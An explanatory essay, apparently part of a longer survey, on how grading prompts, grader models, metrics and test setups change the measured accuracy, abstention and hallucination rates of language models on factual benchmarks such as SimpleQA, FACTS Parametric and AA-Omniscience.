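A paper can report a SimpleQA score without using SimpleQA's grading prompt. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) present a method for storing new information in a model's weights, and use SimpleQA to check that the model keeps its other knowledge. Their grading prompt replaces the original definitions and examples with three short definitions. A reply counts as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know, refuses to answer, or is "too vague to make a factual claim". A reply counts as incorrect if it is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or adds a false claim.

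The *Cortex* rules would change some labels. SimpleQA's prompt labels a reply not attempted if it names one of Obama's daughters and expresses uncertainty about the other. Under the *Cortex* rules, that reply could be labeled incorrect because it is incomplete, or not attempted because it includes an admission of not knowing. "More than 50k" is a factual claim, so it is more likely to count as incomplete, and therefore incorrect, than as too vague. Without the examples, the grading model has little guidance on hedged guesses.

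Zhang and colleagues also shorten the reply before grading it. Their program looks for a marked final answer and, if it finds none, sends the grading model only the last non-blank line. The models receive the question without formatting instructions, so many replies probably have no marked answer. If a reply named Carl Ginet in its first paragraph and ended with a line of advice to check a reliable source, the grading model would receive only the advice and would probably label the reply not attempted.

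The paper compares models before and after an update under the same rules, so this matters little for its purpose. But the 5.8% it reports for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, may not be comparable with a SimpleQA score from another paper.

Other studies have altered or replaced the rules. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even random guesses as attempts and tells the grading model to ignore "linguistic cues", which would include hedges. Under this prompt, an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference. "Goldman or Ginet" arguably covers "Ginet", so the fake-barns reply could be correct here. The same reply could therefore receive any of the three labels, depending on the prompt.

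The label can also depend on what happens when grading fails. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a SimpleQA-style prompt and automatically counts a question as not attempted when the grading model doesn't return a usable label. An answer can therefore be recorded as an abstention because the grading failed.

SimpleQA's own prompt makes such faults more likely, because it instructs the grading model to reply with a word, such as "CORRECT", and a few lines later to return only a letter. A program that looked for the first A, B or C in the output would count both "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT" as abstentions, because the first of those letters in each word is C, which stands for not attempted. In the UK AI Security Institute's newer implementation, documented in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the grading model returns its label through a tool call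 by default, and the original letter matching is optional.

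## How much the choice of grading model matters

Two grading models can apply the same rules to the same reply and label it differently. Most benchmarks use only one grading model, so its mistakes affect the published rates.

Wei and colleagues informally checked SimpleQA's original grader, a version of ChatGPT, by reading 300 graded replies, 100 for each label. They disagreed with the grader on two, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.4% for the true rate of disagreement (derived).

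In another check in the same paper, the grader marked 56 of a human trainer's 1,000 answers as incorrect, and 15 of those 56 were in fact correct. These 15 were only about 1.6% of the trainer's correct answers (derived), but they made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" labels because the trainer made so few real errors. As language models get more questions right, grading mistakes will also make up a growing share of their measured errors.

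### Agreement on short factual answers

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience because it matched manual grading more closely than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-235B did, but they don't say how closely. They also ran the benchmark ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score barely changed. Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

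The same limit applies to FACTS Parametric, where all three grades for each reply come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixed panel, with one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, so they kept the single grader for simplicity. The paper doesn't report how often the graders agreed. A ranking can stay the same even if every model's error rate changes by several points, so this check supports the order of the models more than their error rates.

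*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 replies using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's. The graders agreed on 98.2%, which works out to about 75 disagreements. In most of these, Gemini labelled the reply "partially" or "other" (a label for unattempted and unverifiable answers), while GPT-5 gave a definite verdict. For example, when asked who built a town originally called Beodericsworth, a small model answered that the people of Beodericsworth did. Gemini labelled this "other" and GPT-5 labelled it incorrect.

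Calderon and colleagues leave partial and "other" labels out of their analysis, so these disagreements hardly affect their results. They would affect an attempt rate, because they are about whether a reply is an answer at all. The researchers say that under 5% of all replies get either label. If that holds for this sample, the graders disagreed on more than one in six of the replies Gemini gave those labels (derived). The researchers usually agreed with Gemini, but they had refined the prompt by studying Gemini's errors, which gave Gemini an advantage.

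Two graders can also share a mistake, so comparisons with people's labels are more informative. Moon hand-labelled 300 replies without seeing which model wrote them or what the graders had decided. A separate copy of Claude labelled them too, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. The replies included a random sample of 240 and 60 harder cases, on which the main grading model had disagreed with Moon's simple first-sentence program, which also checks replies for the reference answer.

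In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. The grader agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. These answers were all labelled correct or incorrect, so the check did not test how the grader handles abstentions.

| Study | Grading model | Compared with | Replies | Agreement |
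|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | ChatGPT | The researchers | 300 | 99.3% (derived) |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 4,160 | 98.2% |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two people | 400 | About 98.5% and 96.5% (derived) |
| Moon, random sample | Qwen3-30B | Hand labels | 240 | 97.1% |
| Moon, random sample | gpt-oss-20b | Hand labels | 240 | 95.4% |
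| Moon, harder cases | Qwen3-30B | Hand labels | 60 | 86.7% |
| Moon, harder cases | gpt-oss-20b | Hand labels | 60 | 83.3% |

Moon's two grading models are small enough to run on a good desktop computer, yet they came within a few points of the much larger models on ordinary replies. The simple program did far worse, matching 83.8% of the hand labels in the random sample and 10% in the harder cases.

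### Lenient and strict graders

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the largest comparison of grading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Ten models then graded the answers as correct or incorrect, each with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 graders.

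The 60 graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the least accurate was right 92.7% of the time. On 47 ambiguous answers, where fewer than 90% of the graders agreed, average accuracy was 64.4%. Some drop was inevitable, since the researchers chose these answers because the graders disagreed on them.

Graders with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. This table shows results for five of the ten models, averaged over prompts and effort levels. The last column, which is derived, shows how far each grader's mistakes would move the measured accuracy of the 600 answers.

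| Grading model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, ambiguous answers | Leniency | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9% | 81.4% | 43.2% | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 63.5% | 69.4% | +1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 59.8% | 78.9% | +2.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 64.3% | 41.1% | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 33.7% | 97.2% | +5.6 points |

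As graders, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are only 1.5 points apart in accuracy, but the same answers would score about 6.4 points higher with Gemini (derived), because nearly all of Gemini's mistakes raise the score while Terra's largely cancel out. The direction of a grader's errors therefore matters more for the result than its accuracy, and a tester who reports only accuracy leaves it out.

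The grading prompt also affected leniency. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of grading errors were wrong answers accepted as right, compared with 52.4% for a long prompt with detailed principles and 14 examples. Switching to the long prompt would lower the measured accuracy by about 1.9 points (derived). The long prompt also required graders to reject an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, so part of the difference comes from this stricter rule. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

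The 96.5% is probably too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers took the graders' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so a mistake that almost all of them made would count as correct. The leniency figures may also overstate how lenient graders are on SimpleQA, because an expert-level problem with a worked solution is harder to grade than a birth date.

### Grading errors and apparent reliability

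Grading errors can also mislead a developer about which answers to trust. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied systems that attach a confidence to each answer and withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. A developer has to choose how to calculate that confidence, for instance by using the model's own estimate or adjusting it to fit past results. The usual test is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so a lower score is better.

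In one of the paper's examples, the model estimated the probability that its answer was correct at 1.00, and an adjusted version of that estimate was 0.72. The answer was correct, but an exact-match grader marked it wrong because its wording differed from the reference. With that label, the squared error is 1.00 for the model's estimate and 0.52 for the adjusted one, so the adjustment appears to help. With the correct label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the model's own estimate was better (derived).

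Exact matching rejected 42% of the right answers in the pilot test and accepted none of the wrong ones, so its errors all favoured lower confidence. On 141 answers, the methods chosen using exact-match labels scored 0.239 points better than the model's own estimates according to those labels, but 0.103 points worse according to human labels. With a threshold of 0.8, they would have accepted 57 fewer right answers and rejected only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers. In a second test with new questions, the methods were only 0.017 points worse, which could be due to chance.

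Language models are better graders than exact matching, but they too can reject right answers that are missing from the reference list. On a later set of 400 answers, a grading model that saw only the reference answers gave right answers an average score of about 0.80 and wrong ones about 0.03. Many of the reference lists were incomplete, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are factually right. This should be less of a problem in SimpleQA because its writers aimed for questions with a single answer.

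Letting a grader label answers "unknown" doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. Of the answers that earlier versions of the grader marked as impossible to judge, 79% to 89% were correct, so excluding them would remove mostly correct answers.

### From grading errors to measured rates

If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the effect on the measured rates is simple arithmetic. These probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true type of reply and a column for each label. Multiplying the true shares by the matrix gives the shares that the tester observes. For the error rate, the calculation is:

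observed error rate = *c* × P(labelled incorrect | correct) + *i* × P(labelled incorrect | incorrect) + *a* × P(labelled incorrect | abstention)

GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the bare SimpleQA questions and answered 20.8% wrongly. Suppose these observed shares are the true ones. If a grader labels 3% of the abstentions as incorrect and makes no other mistakes, it adds 63.2 × 0.03, or about 1.9 points, to the error rate, which becomes 22.7%. The attempt rate rises by the same amount, from 36.8% to 38.7%, and the hallucination rate rises from 25% to 27%, while accuracy doesn't change.

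A real grader also makes other mistakes, some of which cancel out. This invented grader grades about 97% of answers correctly, similar to the graders in Moon's random sample.

| True type of reply | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Labelled not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Incorrect | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| Abstention | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The next table applies it to GPT-5-mini and to o4-mini, which rarely abstained. All the "measured" figures are derived.

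| Model | True error rate | Measured error rate | True abstention rate | Measured abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.8% | 22.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.8% | 74.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The same grader raises GPT-5-mini's measured error rate and lowers o4-mini's, even though it treats both models identically. GPT-5-mini abstains often, and the grader can misclassify those abstentions as errors, while o4-mini makes many errors that can be misclassified as something else. This narrows the gap between their measured error rates from 56.0 to 52.6 percentage points.

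The choice of grading model has a small effect compared with the prompt. A sentence telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its error rate by about 56 percentage points. Grading mistakes alone would produce the same increase only if the grader labeled about 88% of the model's abstentions as incorrect (derived), and no grading model in these studies comes close to that rate.

A tester can also run the calculation backwards to estimate the true shares, but this requires a reliable confusion matrix. A sample like Wei and colleagues', with 100 replies for each label, shows how often each label is wrong. To find how often the grader mislabels abstentions, the tester also needs to know how common each label is in the full set of replies.

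### When a few labels change the ranking

Small grading errors can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2%. Opus 4 abstained on 645 of the 1,000 questions and Flash on 31 (derived). If a grader labelled 3% of each model's abstentions as incorrect, Opus 4's score would fall to 27.9% and Flash's would stay at 28.2% (derived). Mislabelling about five of Opus 4's abstentions would be enough to put it below Flash (derived).

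A gap that small could be due to chance anyway, because a different 1,000 questions would give slightly different scores. Adding questions reduces the effect of chance but not of a consistent grading error, so a leaderboard with many questions could show a clear difference between two models that comes entirely from the grader.

Which grading mistakes matter also depends on the metric. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an accuracy of 30.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 has 30.5%, a gap of about two answers out of 2,104 (derived). Wrongly accepting or rejecting a handful of answers could change that order, but confusing abstentions with errors can't, because both count as zero.

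Moon gives a similar warning about one of the study's own results. With a stated threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, setting the threshold outside the model scored slightly higher than a prompt offering "I abstain" as a reply. Regrading two or three of each model's 500 replies in the prompt's favour would erase the difference.

### Errors that differ between models

The calculations above assume that a grader makes the same mistakes with every model, but its mistakes may differ because models word their replies differently. In Moon's study, OLMo 3 often announced an abstention in its first sentence, while OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 almost never did. The first-sentence program therefore found almost no abstentions by those three models. For another model, RL-Zero General, the grading model counted 20% of the replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. Such errors can change a comparison between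 models by far more than the few points in the examples above, though a grading model that reads the whole reply should be less prone to them.

Reply length could be another source of unequal errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier research in which language models acting as judges favoured longer replies, but in most research on such biases the judge picks the better of two replies. A grader that has a short reference answer is less open to that preference. But a longer reply has more places for a hedge or a second candidate answer, so it could be harder to label even for a grader with no length preference. None of the short-answer checks described here measured the effect of length.

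*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* found no evidence that a grader favours answers from its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels about as well on its own answers as on GPT-4o's. With only 200 answers from each model, the study could have missed a bias of a point or two.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that favouritism may explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers so leniently. Their data can't test this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 600 answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash might be just as lenient to other models' answers. Having it grade another company's model on the same questions would show which explanation is right.

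Favouritism is a concern for FACTS Parametric, where a Gemini model is the grader and Gemini models take the top two places. Gemini 3 Pro leads Grok 4, the best model from another company, by about 18 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it by 4.7. To explain even the smaller lead, the grader would have to accept about one in eight of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers while grading Grok 4 perfectly (derived). That seems unlikely for short factual answers, given how closely grading models match human labels. The mixed panel also produced the same ranking, though a bias of one point is harder to rule out.

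### Grading long answers

Grading models are much less reliable when there is no short reference answer to compare with. In FACTS Grounding, another benchmark in the FACTS suite, models write a long reply based on a document, and the grader decides whether the document supports every claim. Cheng and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 320 replies and found that the graders' accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%.

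Even those figures overstate how well the graders did, because about 79% of the replies were fully supported, so a grader that approved everything would have been right 79% of the time. The most accurate grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, approved nearly every reply and caught only 10 of the 68 unsupported ones. GPT-5 with a revised prompt caught 46 of them, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 supported replies (all derived), so its accuracy was lower, at 72%. Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the benchmark's graders, using a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported replies.

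Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 75% to 80% of these long replies correctly, depending on the prompt, but it agreed with GPT-5 on 98.2% of Calderon and colleagues' short answers. Although the second figure measures agreement with another model rather than with people, that difference alone can't explain so large a gap. How well a language model grades long replies is therefore weak evidence of how well it grades short answers like SimpleQA's, and vice versa.

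## Do unequal setups explain why benchmarks disagree?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions in one factual benchmark and 31% in another. The benchmarks differed in both their questions and most parts of their evaluation setup, and either could account for the gap.

The PreciseWikiQA benchmark, from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), is useful for sorting out such cases. For each evaluation, a language model wrote 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so the tested models could not have memorised them. Bang, Ji and colleagues assume that the answers were in the models' training data and call any abstention a "false refusal".

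### The setups side by side

The two SimpleQA rows and the two SimpleQA Verified rows show how different testers ran the same questions.

| Benchmark | Instruction | Reasoning setting | Grading model | Labels | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, original | None | Not fixed | A version of ChatGPT | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | F-score |
| SimpleQA, 2026 rerun | None, or a statement of the scoring | Default | GPT-4.1 | The same three | Accuracy, and scores with penalties |
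| SimpleQA Verified, run by Google | Question, without tools | Not fixed | A language model with Google's rules | The same three | F-score |
| SimpleQA Verified, run by Epoch AI | Guess instruction since August 2026 | Not stated | Unnamed model with Google's rules | The same three | Accuracy |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Permission to abstain | Some models listed at several settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch | The same three, plus partial answer | Net score |
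| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No change announced | Some models listed at several settings | GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | Same as v1 | Net score |
| FACTS Parametric | Not published | Mostly unstated | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three grades averaged | SimpleQA's three, plus unknown | Accuracy |
| PreciseWikiQA | None | No reasoning models tested | Llama-3.1-70B | Refusal, or else correct, incorrect or unverifiable | Three separate rates |

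No two rows are the same, and the setup within a row can change over time. Artificial Analysis replaced the AA-Omniscience grader twice in 2026. It switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of the year, after Google retired the original grader, and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, before version 1.1 came out. The firm's version history mentions regrading for two other tests but not for this one, so scores published as v1 may come from three different graders. Graders agree closely on short answers, so the changes probably moved the scores by a few points at most.

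Testers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0 for models that reply directly and 0.6 for those that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. In the 2026 rerun, Kalai and colleagues left the temperature and all other settings at the defaults of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

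### What the companies' own reports leave out

Companies usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

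The number of questions affects how much of a result could be chance. If a model gets 10% of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could be about 5% to 18%. With 4,000 questions, the range is about 9% to 11% (both derived, 95% intervals). Fortune also reports that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better scores. Outsiders can't easily check this without knowing the original conditions.

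Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, which implies that the added wrong answers slightly outnumbered the added right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 changed in a similar way on AA-Omniscience, where the gains and losses cancelled out.

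A guide to an earlier Anthropic card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives enough figures to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's error rate on one test but not on two others. On 100Q-Hard, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, which leaves about 27% wrong if there were no other labels (derived). For SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, the guide gives only the share of right answers, 70.2% and 70.8%. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 "trails at 6.5%", which could reflect limited knowledge or a low attempt rate.

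For Google, the main issue is the choice of metric. Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy is often the headline metric for SimpleQA, contrary to what Wei and colleagues intended, and cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example. Yet Google's researchers rank models on SimpleQA Verified by F-score. A reader who compares the accuracy in an announcement with the F-score on a leaderboard could see a disagreement caused only by the difference in metrics.

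### Two runs of SimpleQA

The clearest test of a setup's influence is to run the same questions under different setups. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models in September 2025, and Kalai and colleagues tested the same two models for their 2026 paper. They treat the model they call GPT-5-mini as the one OpenAI listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini in 2025.

The 2026 figures here are for bare questions. The last two columns are derived.

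| Model and run | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | 23% |
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 24% |
| o4-mini, 2026 | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | 21% |

GPT-5-mini's attempt rate fell from 48% to 37%, and both models got fewer questions right. With 4,326 questions, chance would rarely change any of these rates by much more than two points (derived), so it can't explain either drop. The questions were the same in both runs, so the remaining explanations are a difference in setup or an update to the models between the runs.

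Several parts of the setup may have differed:

- The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's own tests for its GPT-5 system card, while the 2026 run used OpenRouter.
- The 2026 run used default settings. OpenAI's 2025 article doesn't say how much reasoning the models did.
- GPT-4.1 graded the 2026 replies. The 2025 article doesn't name a grader.
- The 2025 article doesn't give the prompt, so OpenAI may have sent more than the bare question.

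A higher answering threshold can't be the whole explanation. It would mainly have removed the answers GPT-5-mini was least sure of, which should have been right less often than the rest. But the drop in right answers was about half as large as the drop in attempts (derived), while 46% of all its attempts in 2025 were right. And o4-mini lost more than three points of accuracy while still answering nearly everything.

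The grader is also an unlikely cause. To turn the 2026 abstention rate into the 2025 one, a grader would have to count more than one in six abstentions as attempts and mark about half of those correct (derived). None of the grading models discussed earlier made that many mistakes with short answers. If the models reasoned less in 2026, that could explain why both gave fewer right answers, but neither publication tests this.

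Despite these changes, o4-mini had the higher accuracy in both runs and GPT-5-mini had the higher F-score. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on FACTS Parametric, which has different questions and a different grader. o4-mini had an accuracy of 20.4% and an F-score of 21.6%, while GPT-5-mini had 16.0% and 24.2%. So the disagreement about which model is better comes mainly from the metric. The instruction also matters, since GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy when both models were told to guess.

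### The same replies ranked differently

Two metrics can also rank models differently within a single run. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5, but GPT-5 is more often right when it attempts an answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct given attempted | Abstained | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7% |

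Cheng and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which guessing raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on attempted questions. GPT-5 and o3 may have about the same knowledge. GPT-5 would match o3's accuracy if it answered the questions it skipped and got just 10% of them right (derived). That rate is realistic, since GPT-5-mini came close to it when told to guess on SimpleQA and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better.

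The 1.3-point lead in accuracy is also smaller than each model's margin of error of 2.1 points either way. There is little reason to think that o3 has more knowledge than GPT-5. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 has more knowledge either, because GPT-5 didn't answer some questions that o3 attempted.

GPT-5-mini's rank changes much more, from 14th of the 15 models on accuracy to seventh on accuracy when it attempts an answer, because it abstained on 67.6% of the questions. The main FACTS ranking places it among the weakest models in the test, although about half of the answers it gave were right.

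Model rankings by hallucination rate can also reverse, because benchmarks define the rate differently. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong and unverifiable answers by the number of questions attempted, while AA-Omniscience divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. The next table applies both formulas to the same PreciseWikiQA results.

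| Model | Accuracy | Abstained | Hallucination rate, PreciseWikiQA | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience's formula (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 4.1% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0% | 56.7% | 56% | 30% |

GPT-4o hallucinates less than Claude 3 Sonnet by PreciseWikiQA's definition but three times as much by AA-Omniscience's, even when both definitions are applied to the same replies. Both hallucination rates are correct, because GPT-4o is more reliable when it answers, while Claude 3 Sonnet is less likely to answer when it would be wrong.

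### Differences between models that remain

Llama-3.1-70B abstained on 52% of the questions in PreciseWikiQA and Llama-3.3-70B on 20%. Both models had the same setup, so unequal setups can't explain the difference. They are also the same size, so the gap probably comes from how Meta trained them. Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points, because the grader identified abstentions with 97% accuracy when Bang and colleagues checked it.

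In the same test, GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the questions, and the two Claude 3 models on 57% and 64%. Bang and colleagues note that this matches earlier SimpleQA results for these models. The two benchmarks have different questions and graders, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on one test's questions or grader.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved consistently under different instructions, abstaining often both on Epoch AI's bare questions and on AA-Omniscience, which allows abstention. Jackson and colleagues don't list each model's attempt rate, but their accuracy and hallucination rates give a close estimate. A model's error rate is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get fully right. Adding its accuracy gives the share it answered either correctly or wrongly, and the rest are abstentions or partial answers. All columns after the second in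 the table are derived.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Right or wrong | Abstained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 0.26 × 84% = 22% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 0.81 × 61% = 49% | 88% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0.64 × 61% = 39% | 78% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 rarely abstained on bare SimpleQA questions, so Haiku abstained far more than either in both settings. The questions, instructions and reasoning settings all differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. For example, Jackson and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Kalai and colleagues used the default. But Haiku and GPT-5 received the same instruction on AA-Omniscience, so a difference in instructions can't explain why Haiku abstained so much more there.

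FACTS Parametric allows a wider comparison. The SimpleQA figures in the next table come from runs that used bare questions. Those for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are from Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified, and the rest are from the 2026 rerun of the full SimpleQA set.

| Model | Abstained, SimpleQA | Abstained, FACTS Parametric | Abstained, AA-Omniscience v1 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | – | At most 62% |
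| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 31% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 68% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% (derived) | 14% | – |
| GPT-5 | 7% (derived) | 13% | At most 12% |
| Grok 4 | 4% (derived) | 8% | At most 22% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 11% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% (derived) | 1% | – |

Six models appear in both the 2026 rerun and FACTS Parametric, and their order by abstention rate is almost the same. GPT-5-mini abstains most in both, followed by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro abstains least. Only Grok 4 and o4-mini swap places. If the setups caused most of the differences between models, the order would probably have changed more.

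This agreement is about the models' defaults, and a prompt can override them, as the instruction to guess did for GPT-5-mini.

### Changes with more than one possible cause

A model's results can also differ between two benchmarks because the questions differ. FACTS Parametric kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly, so it may be especially hard for a model with similar gaps in its knowledge. Rankings also vary by subject. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, which used the same setup throughout, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. About 3% of the questions in both SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA have wrong answer keys, which change a model's error rate much more than its attempt rate. Sampling error is small on tests this large. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of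 AA-Omniscience v1.1, net scores on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points and had a correlation of 0.991.

One disagreement comes mainly from a change in the questions. Most models score lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 than on the first version. Artificial Analysis attributes this to removing questions that had become too easy, so the drop doesn't mean that the models got worse.

It is harder to explain why Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of SimpleQA questions but only 14% of FACTS Parametric questions. The model was right on about 55% of its SimpleQA attempts (derived) but only 35.5% of its FACTS attempts. If it had found the FACTS questions harder and kept the same threshold for answering, it should have abstained more on them.

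An instruction to answer could have caused this, since Cheng and colleagues don't publish the prompt. But GPT-5, Grok 4 and o4-mini all abstained more on FACTS than on SimpleQA, so such an instruction would have had to affect mainly Claude models. Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate also fell by about half. Reasoning is another possible cause, because Cheng and colleagues label their version of Sonnet 4.5 "Thinking" in one table, while Epoch AI doesn't state a reasoning setting. The wording of the questions may matter too, because FACTS includes short queries like those people type into a search engine, such as "kevin abstract hometown", and Claude may treat these differently from full questions. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

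Grok 4 also changed more than GPT-5 did, from 4% on SimpleQA to as much as 22% on AA-Omniscience. It may respond more strongly to permission to abstain. Its score also rose more than GPT-5's when Kalai and colleagues stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers. However, some of the 22% may be partial answers, and AA-Omniscience's professional questions may expose more gaps in Grok 4's knowledge.

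No single correction would make two benchmarks comparable, because the same changes can affect models differently. FACTS Search, another test in the FACTS suite, gives models a search engine and harder questions than FACTS Parametric, often with several steps. GPT-5-mini abstained on 67.6% of the questions in FACTS Parametric and 22.5% in FACTS Search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's abstention rate rose from 1.9% to 12.6%. A fixed adjustment that made GPT-5-mini's two rates match would widen the gap between Gemini's. To measure how much of such a change comes from the setup, a tester has to keep the questions the same and change one part of the setup at a time.

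## Comparing models with the setup held equal

Even when every model gets the same setup, the tester's choice of setup determines what the comparison measures. A complete comparison requires three runs on the same questions.

In the first run, the prompt tells each model to guess. This removes most of the differences in willingness to answer, so accuracy shows how much each model can recall. Accuracy understates recall for a model that still abstains, so the tester should report the remaining abstentions beside it.

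The second run uses only the question and measures the model's default behaviour when the prompt does not state the penalty for an error.

The third is a series of runs with stated penalties, which measures whether the model can adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. A penalty of 0 amounts to an instruction to guess, so the tester needs only three more prompts.

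GPT-5 and Grok 4 had almost the same accuracy when told to guess, but when told that a wrong answer would lose one point, Grok 4 scored 0.22 and GPT-5 scored 0.18. These scores alone don't explain the difference. A model would score about 0.22 by answering 44% of the questions and getting 75% of those right, or by answering 73% and getting 65% of those right (both derived). Testers therefore have to report, for each penalty, the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were right.

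### From single points to a curve

Each penalty gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis is the attempt rate, which *Do I Really Know?* (2026) and many other papers call coverage, and the vertical axis is the share of attempts that are correct. The points should form a curve that falls to the right, because a model that answers more questions has to include lower-confidence answers.

This table shows the curves of two invented models. Model A is the one from the first section's example, whose chances of being right range from 5% to 95%. Model B can answer more questions correctly but is worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

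| Attempt rate | A's attempts that are right | B's attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 68% |
| 20% | 90% | 72% |

Suppose model A answers half of the bare questions and gets 75% of those right, while model B answers all of them and gets 60% right. A leaderboard that lists accuracy on attempted questions would make A look more knowledgeable. However, B is ahead when both models answer everything, and A is ahead when both answer half or less. B therefore suits someone who needs an answer to every question, and A suits someone who can tolerate few errors.

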